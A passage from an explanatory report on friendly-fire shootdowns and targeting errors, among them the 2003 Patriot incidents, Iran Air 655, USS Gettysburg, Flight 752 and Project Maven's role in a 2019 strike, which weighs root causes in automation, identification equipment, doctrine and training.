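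Accounts differ on what Patriot had misclassified. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command's summary states that a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's coordination centre, which then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries made the mistake and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but says the summary gave no reason for the misidentification.

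In his 2007 review Hawley also described the jet as misclassified, but in his 2017 account he attributed the missile report to electromagnetic interference, which created a track where there was no missile. In that account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker to find the target, and found the F/A-18. If this is right, narrowing the rule for ballistic missiles might not have saved the pilot, because the rule could have worked as intended on false data. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in the Patriot incidents.

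An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence after launch to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted that they knew for certain they had engaged the F/A-18.

The F-16 incident happened on 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost and before the Navy jet was. A Patriot radar locked on to the F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an AGM-88 missile that damaged the radar but injured no one, Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The AGM-88 is an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the Patriot crew in Kuwait had thought they were shooting at. The Defense Science Board's task force reported that the pilot's side believed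 the battery was an enemy one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the battery as preparing to fire, which would mean that each side had misidentified the other.

Such radar locks were not rare. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Lambeth, who found that more than a few aircrews had to manoeuvre sharply, drop chaff (strips that confuse radar) and call airborne controllers to get a Patriot to release its lock. The three known incidents therefore understate how often Patriot crews tracked friendly aircraft as possible targets.

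### Where the British and American accounts differ

The British and American inquiries into the Tornado ran in parallel and shared information. The RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. Even so, the public accounts published on 14 May 2004 differed in emphasis.

Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules but criticised the rules themselves. The first five of the eight factors it listed concern Patriot and how the US Army used it, and the sixth is the fault in the Tornado. Caplin (2004), a British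 defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

Each government emphasized causes that were convenient for it. The American statement attributed the error to a British component, while the British summary focused mostly on American equipment and doctrine. The British account explains more because it shows why a missing IFF reply was enough to get an aircraft shot down.

The US Army was much harsher in private, and largely agreed with the RAF about training. Hawley's 2007 review quotes the Army's classified inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard" and criticised training that relied on "rote drills". The Army had already acknowledged, in a briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened the officers'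 ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but traced the friendly-fire incidents to broader weaknesses in IFF, data sharing and automation. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements, with new displays, software and training to support this, and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. Its public summary does not cover the anti-radiation criteria.

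How long the crew had to decide is also unresolved. The RAF board put it at about one minute, whereas Hawley's 2007 review puts the decision time for the Tornado at less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different starting points. The crew might have queried the track through the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the computer's label.

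### Rule, IFF fault, doctrine or training

The table applies the two tests for a root cause to the main candidates, then compares each candidate with the second shootdown.

| Condition | Would correcting it have saved the Tornado? | Would it prevent similar errors? | Did it contribute to the F/A-18's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad anti-radiation criteria | Probably | Yes, where the computer takes jets for such missiles | No |
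| Fault in the Tornado's IFF | Yes, in the board's judgement | Hardly, beyond that aircraft | No |
| Doctrine of firing early and trusting the system | Probably | Yes, at some risk from real missiles | Probably |
| Crew training | Possibly | Yes, if the doctrine also changed | Probably |

The classification criteria are the strongest candidate for the cause of the Tornado shootdown, assuming that a rule based on Iraq's weapons would have excluded a jet on a normal descent. The IFF fault passes the first test just as well, since the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. But repairing one transponder would not protect the next aircraft. Some transponders were certain to fail over so many sorties, and a safe rule has to allow for that. The missing cockpit warning is a better candidate than the fault itself, because a warning would have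 let any crew with a failed transponder use the special return procedure.

Doctrine is harder to judge, because a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but a crew who wait while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose their radar and their lives. The case for waiting, like the case for a narrower classification rule, depends on how likely such a missile was in Iraq. Training is hard to separate from doctrine, because more practice at engaging early might only have made crews fire faster.

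Hawley looks for an earlier cause. In 2004 his team at the Army Research Laboratory examined the shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the Army's head of air defence. Vane asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that they mostly can't, because people who only supervise an automated system lose track of the situation and need time to catch up when something goes wrong. Air defence crews rarely have that time.

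The team's explanation starts with "undisciplined automation", its term for engineers automating as much as they could and leaving operators to handle the rest without checking whether people could do it. The Army then failed to act on the misclassifications in its tests, encouraged crews to trust the system, drilled them in routines and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley argues that by the time the war began, such accidents were likely.

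Unlike the anti-radiation rule or the Tornado's IFF fault, this explanation covers both shootdowns. It is difficult to test, because investigators cannot replay 20 years of Army decisions the way they can rerun a recorded track with a narrower rule. Hawley also had a personal stake in it, because he had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. Still, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot", and the Defense Science Board independently recommended more operator control. The broad rule and the doctrine of trusting it are the best-supported root causes of the Tornado loss, but the cause common to both losses is the Army's reliance on crews to catch errors that it had not prepared them to recognise.

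### Corrections and later cases

The quickest correction came after the F/A-18's loss, when the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to request permission when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

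The RAF's corrections concerned its own aircraft and procedures. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The board could not change American software, so it asked for the American inquiries to receive its full report and for British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on what the US did. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing the recommendations.

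The US Army revised Patriot's software and tried out a larger command post at battalion level, having concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements on their own. Hawley's team watched the 2006 test of the new package, in which simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had finished their scheduled training but had not reached the required performance, and Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. This supports Hawley's view that better software alone would not solve the problem.

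The Army made some lasting changes. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to check a track's label. Hawley wrote in *Controlling Armed Robots* that it was also moving away from fully automatic operation, "albeit slowly". But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and operational tests still produced similar errors, especially when events departed from the script.

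Evidence from combat since 2003 is much weaker. On 26 August 2024 the Ukrainian pilot Oleksii Mes died when his F-16 crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack. A member of Ukraine's parliament blamed a Patriot battery and poor coordination between units, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukrainian F-16 Crashes in Combat, Killing Pilot* noted that nobody had presented evidence for this. Two unnamed senior US military officials thought friendly fire from a Patriot was unlikely, according to The Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* (2024).

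Later sources again suggested that a Patriot had shot down the F-16. The EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine’s F-16 Fighter Jet* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the batteries sent to Ukraine lacked Link 16, a data link that gives its users a shared picture of the airspace. Without it, they would have been isolated in a similar way to the battery in Kuwait. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua treats the shootdown as fact but acknowledges that the state has not officially disclosed it. No finding has been published, so misidentification by a Patriot is plausible but unproven.

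It is also uncertain what shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew members had ejected safely. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous sources had told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, which would mean that Patriot's classification rules played no part.

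## Wrong or misread radar pictures: Iran Air 655 and USS Gettysburg

In the Tornado case, Patriot's computer gave a friendly jet a false label and the crew believed it. Crews on two American cruisers fired at the wrong target for other reasons. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because people on board misread or misreported the data from its Aegis system. Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off, so more accurate radar would have done little to help. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets after faults in its identification and data-sharing equipment had left them on the screen as unknown contacts.

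### A climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran for a half-hour flight to Dubai. Military aircraft used the same airport, and the US Navy knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Seven minutes after take-off, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

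Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains its findings and endorsements. The Navy sent the ship's data tapes by hand to a laboratory in Virginia. Engineers there recovered the airliner's track and a record of every button the main console operators had pressed, and investigators compared these data with the crew's testimony. Times in the table are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

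| Time | Aegis recording | Crew's reports and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, 47 miles away, civilian code | Labelled "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles, civilian code only | Operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | Captain plans to fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; an officer suggests an airliner |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Captain holds fire; radio warnings continue |
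| 06:53 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet, 12 miles | Captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles | First missile hits |

The airliner never descended before the missile hit it. The ship's radio warnings gave the airliner's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, so some of the crew were reading out the correct, rising figures while others prepared to fight an F-14. Witnesses later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet and a speed of 445 knots around the time of launch, but the tapes show 12,950 feet and 385 knots. Fogarty concluded that one witness's figure of 7,800 feet was the altitude of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the hit.

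The ship's report to headquarters that day repeated the false altitude, speed and military code. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then told the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had stayed inside the 20-mile-wide corridor, about three miles from the centre.

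Aegis did not produce the label "F-14". Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type, and its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one on radar. But under a written rule, the crew labeled every track leaving Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so the airliner had a hostile label before anyone mentioned a fighter. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, which makes this default label more important. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered the rule corrected.

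### How a military code became attached to the airliner

Flight 655's transponder replied to queries with code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. About three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply, which only military aircraft send. American intelligence associated its code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced this over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the captain's large displays.

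Fogarty's explanation depends on how a separate IFF display worked. When the supervisor selected the airliner near the runway, the display began to show transponder replies from that area, called the read gate. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the read gate stayed over Bandar Abbas until an operator moved it by hand. The supervisor left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions, known as ducting, could carry a radio signal from the ground at Bandar Abbas to the ship. A reply from a parked military aircraft would then have appeared on the supervisor's display as if it came from the airliner.

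The tapes support the part of this explanation about the gate. They also show that Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. But investigators could not identify the aircraft that sent the stray signal. It could have been a transport plane or an older fighter on the airfield as easily as an F-14.

The central track record was correct, but the IFF display required the operator to remember that a selected aircraft and its read gate could separate. Fogarty recommended making the gate follow the selected track automatically. Because this change would protect other crews from the same mistake, the display's design is a better candidate for a root cause than the supervisor's lapse.

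The crew had chances to correct the label. The supervisor checked the airline schedule, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy historian's account, adds that the dark control room and a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai made the schedule harder to use. An officer who saw the aircraft climbing stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

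### The false descent and the reused track number

Investigators never fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. These reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data to the rest of the team. The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began reporting a descent, although the coordinator's console would have shown a climb. Three other crew members supported the claim, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

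A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which a person convinced of a particular story may unconsciously reject or alter information that does not fit it. The coordinator believed an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and an attacking dive was the natural next event in that story. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July, and the crew remembered the Iraqi air attack on USS Stark a year earlier. The battle added to the stress. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear that equipment fell in the control room.

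Rogers's principal adviser on air warfare passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This was close to the opposite of automation bias, because he trusted sailors whose own instruments contradicted their reports.

Scenario fulfillment fits the facts but is hard to test. The doctors arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and replaying the tapes cannot show what the coordinator perceived. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out only the range, or confused it with the altitude. As the aircraft approached, the range in miles fell from 12 to 11 to 10, and a listener could have mistaken these numbers for altitudes in thousands of feet.

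Rogers had another explanation, based on a reused track number. Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which shared data with Vincennes over Link 11, had numbered the same aircraft 4131. At 06:48 the cruiser's system correctly matched the two, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Cox writes that when Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the aircraft now numbered 4474, an American jet returning to its carrier.

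Some of the recorded data support Captain Rogers's account. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes selected the new track 4474 for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew wrongly reported for the airliner. For a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) statistically compared the system data with the crew's recollections and interviewed Rogers. The analysis supported Rogers's account and found stress less important than the official inquiry had suggested.

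Fogarty denied that the data link had caused any mix-up, arguing that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That doesn't answer Rogers's argument about someone using the airliner's old number, 4474.

The timing is a bigger problem for Rogers. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute five years after the shootdown, he had announced his intention to fire before the airliner came within 20 miles. By his own account, the other aircraft appeared on his screens only when the airliner was at about that distance. The reused number, 4474, could still have influenced his final decision, but the tapes suggest that it had disappeared from the system by about 06:53:45, when the false altitudes began to reach him. The reuse may explain the wrong speed and the earlier descent that a few operators remembered, but expectation, or confusion between range and altitude, better explains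 the last reports.

The commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the final report to the captain might have been "pivotal", whereas Crowe doubted that any one piece of information would have settled the issue. Both endorsed the inquiry, which found that the four large screens in front of the captain and his advisers could not show altitude in real time. They had to look at small readouts on their consoles or rely on what others told them. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens, and Crowe suggested a simple indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

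### What the Fogarty report left out

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that no one in the Navy had been negligent. The inquiry also concluded that Iran shared responsibility for the shootdown because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle. Crowe went further and called Iran's conduct the "proximate cause".

Critics object that the inquiry concentrated on the last few minutes and neglected how the ship got into that position. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Vincennes had been heading for the gunboats at top speed for half an hour. It entered Iranian territorial waters at about 06:40, and Rogers received permission to fire at 06:41. The gunboats did not turn towards the cruiser until 06:42. The public report mentioned neither the entry into Iranian waters nor the time of the turn, and Crowe acknowledged both to Congress only in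 1992.

Cox confirms that the ship was in Iranian waters, against standing orders, and that the Navy initially removed this fact from the public version. The gunboats fired first, but only about ten rounds ahead of the cruiser's helicopter, probably as a warning. If Rogers had stayed away, he would have had more time and fewer distractions when the airliner appeared. Fogarty treated the surface battle mainly as an explanation for stress, but it was partly the result of decisions that the inquiry should have examined.

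The article also criticises the inquiry for leaving contradictions in the testimony unresolved. At least four people in the control room said that the airliner had taken off towards the north-east, although it had gone south-west. Fogarty offered no opinion on whether the console operators had told the truth about the descent. It is reasonable to suspect that some witnesses adjusted their stories, but the inquiry did not establish this. Honest memory errors are also common after a disaster.

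The frigate Sides was about 18 miles away and had much the same data. Its captain, David Carlson, judged the supposed F-14 harmless because it was climbing, slow and not using its radar. Some of his crew had recognised its code as civilian. But when Carlson heard that Vincennes intended to shoot, he assumed that an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team on board "must know something I don't know". He told the Naval Institute that properly processing the available information could have prevented the shootdown, and that he was partly responsible because he had not spoken up.

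Fogarty recommended no discipline. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon faulted Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a memorandum directing Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, but the person's name is blacked out.

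### Two missiles fired at returning jets

Gettysburg is the same class of cruiser as Vincennes. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the ship was the first of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included major improvements to its air defences. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen.

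The Navy released its 152-page command investigation in December 2025. Marine Corps Times published the most detailed public chronology, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds further details. The times below are in GMT, so late evening on 21 December is early morning on 22 December in the Red Sea.

- **About 17:00.** American aircraft left to strike Houthi targets. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the mission, and not every unit had received the plan for defending against air attack.
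- **About 18:00 to just after 21:00.** The Link 16 data link between the ships and jets stopped working.
- **Later that evening.** The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew had expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern.
- **Shortly before 23:25.** Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land. An airborne radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. Observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.
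- **23:25.** Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F approaching the carrier. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labelled an anti-ship cruise missile. Over a voice circuit came the words "Stop shooting at us."
- **By 23:26.** The cruiser had fired a second SM-2, at another F/A-18 about a minute behind the first.
- **Until almost 23:30.** The battle watch captain, who was supposed to monitor the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

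The first jet's pilot and weapons officer had been refuelling other aircraft. They thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. In the second jet, the pilot switched on the afterburners and told the weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor burned out. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

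### Why friendly aircraft appeared as unknown contacts

Investigators found faults in both of the systems that should have identified these jets to the cruiser as friendly. The jets' transponders should have answered the cruiser's IFF queries, and Link 16 should have carried the jets' own reports of their identity and position.

Link 16 had been performing badly for weeks. The ship's IFF also had several intermittent faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, and replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, sometimes did not appear. At other times the ship failed to match IFF replies with radar tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines data from several ships and aircraft. A jet could therefore reply correctly to a query, but the crew might not see the reply beside the right track. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

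The unknown label alone did not identify either jet as a cruise missile, but a plane coming in to land on a carrier resembles a missile aimed at it, since both are fast objects heading straight for the ship. That night, the strike group shot down two real anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

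The crew on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty, which made its silence much more misleading. A missile never sends a friendly reply. If a working IFF displays replies from a share *r* of friendly aircraft, then a missing reply is

1 / (1 − *r*)

times as likely for a missile as for a friendly jet. With an invented *r* of 0.98, this comes to 50, and silence is strong evidence of danger. If faults reduce *r* to 0.5, it comes to only 2. The screen looks the same in both cases, so operators can interpret it correctly only if someone tells them about the fault.

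According to TWZ, people had known about the faults but had not reported them properly up the chain of command. A senior Navy surface officer told reporters that the problem getting IFF to work with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has introduced 15 changes to combat training.

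### The findings on the captain and crew

The investigators held Hodges responsible for the decision to fire and called it wrong in light of "the totality of information available". They said Hodges had poor awareness of the situation and the team in the control room could not help him regain it. TWZ quotes them as calling the decision "neither responsible nor prudent", while Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* gives the phrase as "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

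Fogarty judged Rogers mainly by what his crew had told him, whereas the Gettysburg investigators applied a stricter test and considered everything the captain could have known. They would probably have judged Rogers more harshly, because his ship's data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

According to Task & Purpose, the investigators also faulted others in the strike group besides Hodges. They found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. They also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Some calls to cease fire went unheard and others were ignored. Vice Admiral George Wikoff,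 the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed to assess the risks that had built up in the group.

Poor preparation made such interventions less likely. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had returned to the Red Sea a few days before the shootdown. A member of the group told investigators that their joint exercise had lasted two days, which left no time to try a different approach when something went wrong.

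The Navy's public summary gives a narrower explanation than the investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, although the investigators had documented faults in both and the Navy was paying to correct them.

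The equipment faults were arguably a root cause. A working IFF would probably have identified both jets, and correcting a defect found across the fleet protects other crews too. Better communication might also have prevented the first shot, since the carrier's staff should have known that their own jets were still coming in to land. Communication offered another chance to prevent the second shot, after the warning over the voice circuit. The equipment faults don't rule out training as a cause, because part of the crew's job was to know when the equipment had failed.

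Outsiders cannot examine all the reasoning behind these findings because the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions. It also blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments. Hodges's name does not appear in the released report. A senior official said that the Navy had taken action against those involved but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Kirk Lippold, a retired officer who commanded USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know the root causes and who had been held accountable.

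The jets' crews had also doubted that the Navy was correcting the problem. Their accounts of the incident reached social media months before the investigation came out. Marine Corps Times reports that investigators attributed the disclosures to frustration over an apparent lack of accountability. Central Command's first statement had mentioned only the jet that was shot down, not the one that the second missile narrowly missed.

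### Flight 752 and a radar pointing the wrong way

A radar can also detect an aircraft but show it in the wrong place. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization reported in July 2020 that the unit's crew had failed to realign the system with north after moving to a new position, which introduced an error of 107 degrees. The airliner was to the south-east, on a bearing of about 143 degrees, but the display showed it to the west-south-west, at about 250 degrees. An aircraft that had just left Tehran's main airport therefore seemed to be flying towards the capital from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and the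 unit fired two missiles without the required permission.

The misalignment explains how an airliner could look out of place, but not why the crew did not notice the error. They should have been able to detect such a large offset by comparing the display with a known landmark or ordinary air traffic. The misalignment also does not explain why Iran kept its civilian airspace open while its air defence forces were expecting an American attack.

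Canada, which lost 85 citizens and permanent residents, had a government forensic team examine the case. In June 2021 the team reported that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for the conditions that made the shootdown possible, and said Iran had not provided enough evidence to support its explanation.

International aviation rules normally give the inquiry to the country where an aircraft crashes, so Iran investigated its own armed forces. After Iran's final report in March 2021, the head of Canada's Transportation Safety Board complained that it described what had happened without explaining the underlying reasons. Ukraine's foreign minister called the report an attempt to hide the truth. The 107-degree error is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from records that Iran controls.

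### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Even less is public about the three American F-15Es shot down over Kuwait in March 2026. The attacker may have been a Patriot crew or, according to anonymous sources, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Neither the American nor the Kuwaiti government is known to have published a finding on why the attacker took the jets for enemies.

New Lines Magazine treats the incident as a warning about AI, but also asks whether the crew, the software or both failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals. If a fighter pilot fired, he may have misidentified the jets by sight or on his own radar, or a ground controller may have told him they were hostile. The controller may have misjudged a correct radar picture, as the crew of Vincennes did, or relied on a false label from a shared network. Only some of these errors would involve automation, and all of them could happen without a learned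 model.

To tell the possible causes apart, investigators would need the Kuwaiti jet's radar and weapons recordings, the controllers' voice tapes, and the track data on the jet's and controllers' screens. They would also have to check whether the F-15Es' transponders were working and whether the Kuwaitis had the right codes to query them.

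## Errors by learned models: Project Maven and Lavender

Learned models used by armed forces make different kinds of errors depending on their task. Project Maven recognises objects in images. Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza, scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

An analyst can check whether a model has correctly identified a tank in a photograph by looking at the same photograph. Phone records don't directly show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so a model can only look for habits that known members share, and other people may share them too. An analyst who doubts the result needs separate evidence about the person, which may be slow to find or may not exist.

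The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, writes that learned models can help people sort masses of data "if definable signatures exist". A tank has a fairly definite signature, but it is much less clear that a militant does. The institute adds that learned models can work at a larger scale than people, but not necessarily more accurately.

### The van at Barisha

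On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

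The strike hit a van carrying three men. It killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat said they had been working at an olive press and the cousins were driving him home.

Maven's detection was correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is true, the error was the later judgement that the men inside were hostile, and nobody has reported that Maven made that judgement. A more accurate recognition model would also have detected the van. The deaths may still have depended on the detection, since without it the troops might have noticed the van too late or not at all. But the root cause must be what people did with the detection, because the detection itself was not a fault that anyone could correct.

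The best evidence about that is a redacted Pentagon assessment from June 2020, which NPR obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) uses it to reconstruct the last minute before the strike. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought other people. The van turned towards the compound and drove about 165 metres without being warned. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it, then hit it when it kept moving. Even at 15 mph, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

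The military treated the failure to stop as a sign of hostility. A pilot then reported secondary explosions, which suggested that the van was carrying weapons, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. Officials also dropped an early claim that someone had fired from the van. When the men ran, US forces fired at them again, although a fleeing civilian would look the same from the air as a fleeing enemy. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon official, told NPR (2019) that the renewed fire matched an American practice of attacking people who seem to be enemies fleeing a strike.

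Central Command rejected the claim of civilian harm as "not credible" and did not order a formal investigation. It apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst who worked on the assessment recommended a top-secret annex listing any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record of one. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the assessment focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably given what they knew. Fogarty judged the captain of Vincennes in much the same way. In both cases, finding that people had acted reasonably did not explain why their information was wrong.

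The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting but never released the results, Shabibi writes. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The military has not published the image that Maven processed, the label it returned or what the commander heard about it. It would matter, for example, whether someone passed on "vehicle" or "enemy vehicle".

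### How accurately Maven recognises objects

The best-known figures for Maven date from 2024. According to Bloomberg's reporting, relayed by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. No newer public test compares the software with people, but Manson's book and her 2026 interviews explain why the results varied so much.

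Maven's first models came from commercial software that could recognise wedding cakes and bridal veils. On drone video they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus, Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). The software also classified each frame separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off as the video played. Operators in Somalia found this distracting and stopped using the software, Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). They started using it again after a specialist helped them adjust the settings and it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had seen.

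*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites an accuracy of about 80% a week into the first combat trials. The two figures may measure different things, because a model can find most of the real objects in an area even if most of its detections are wrong.

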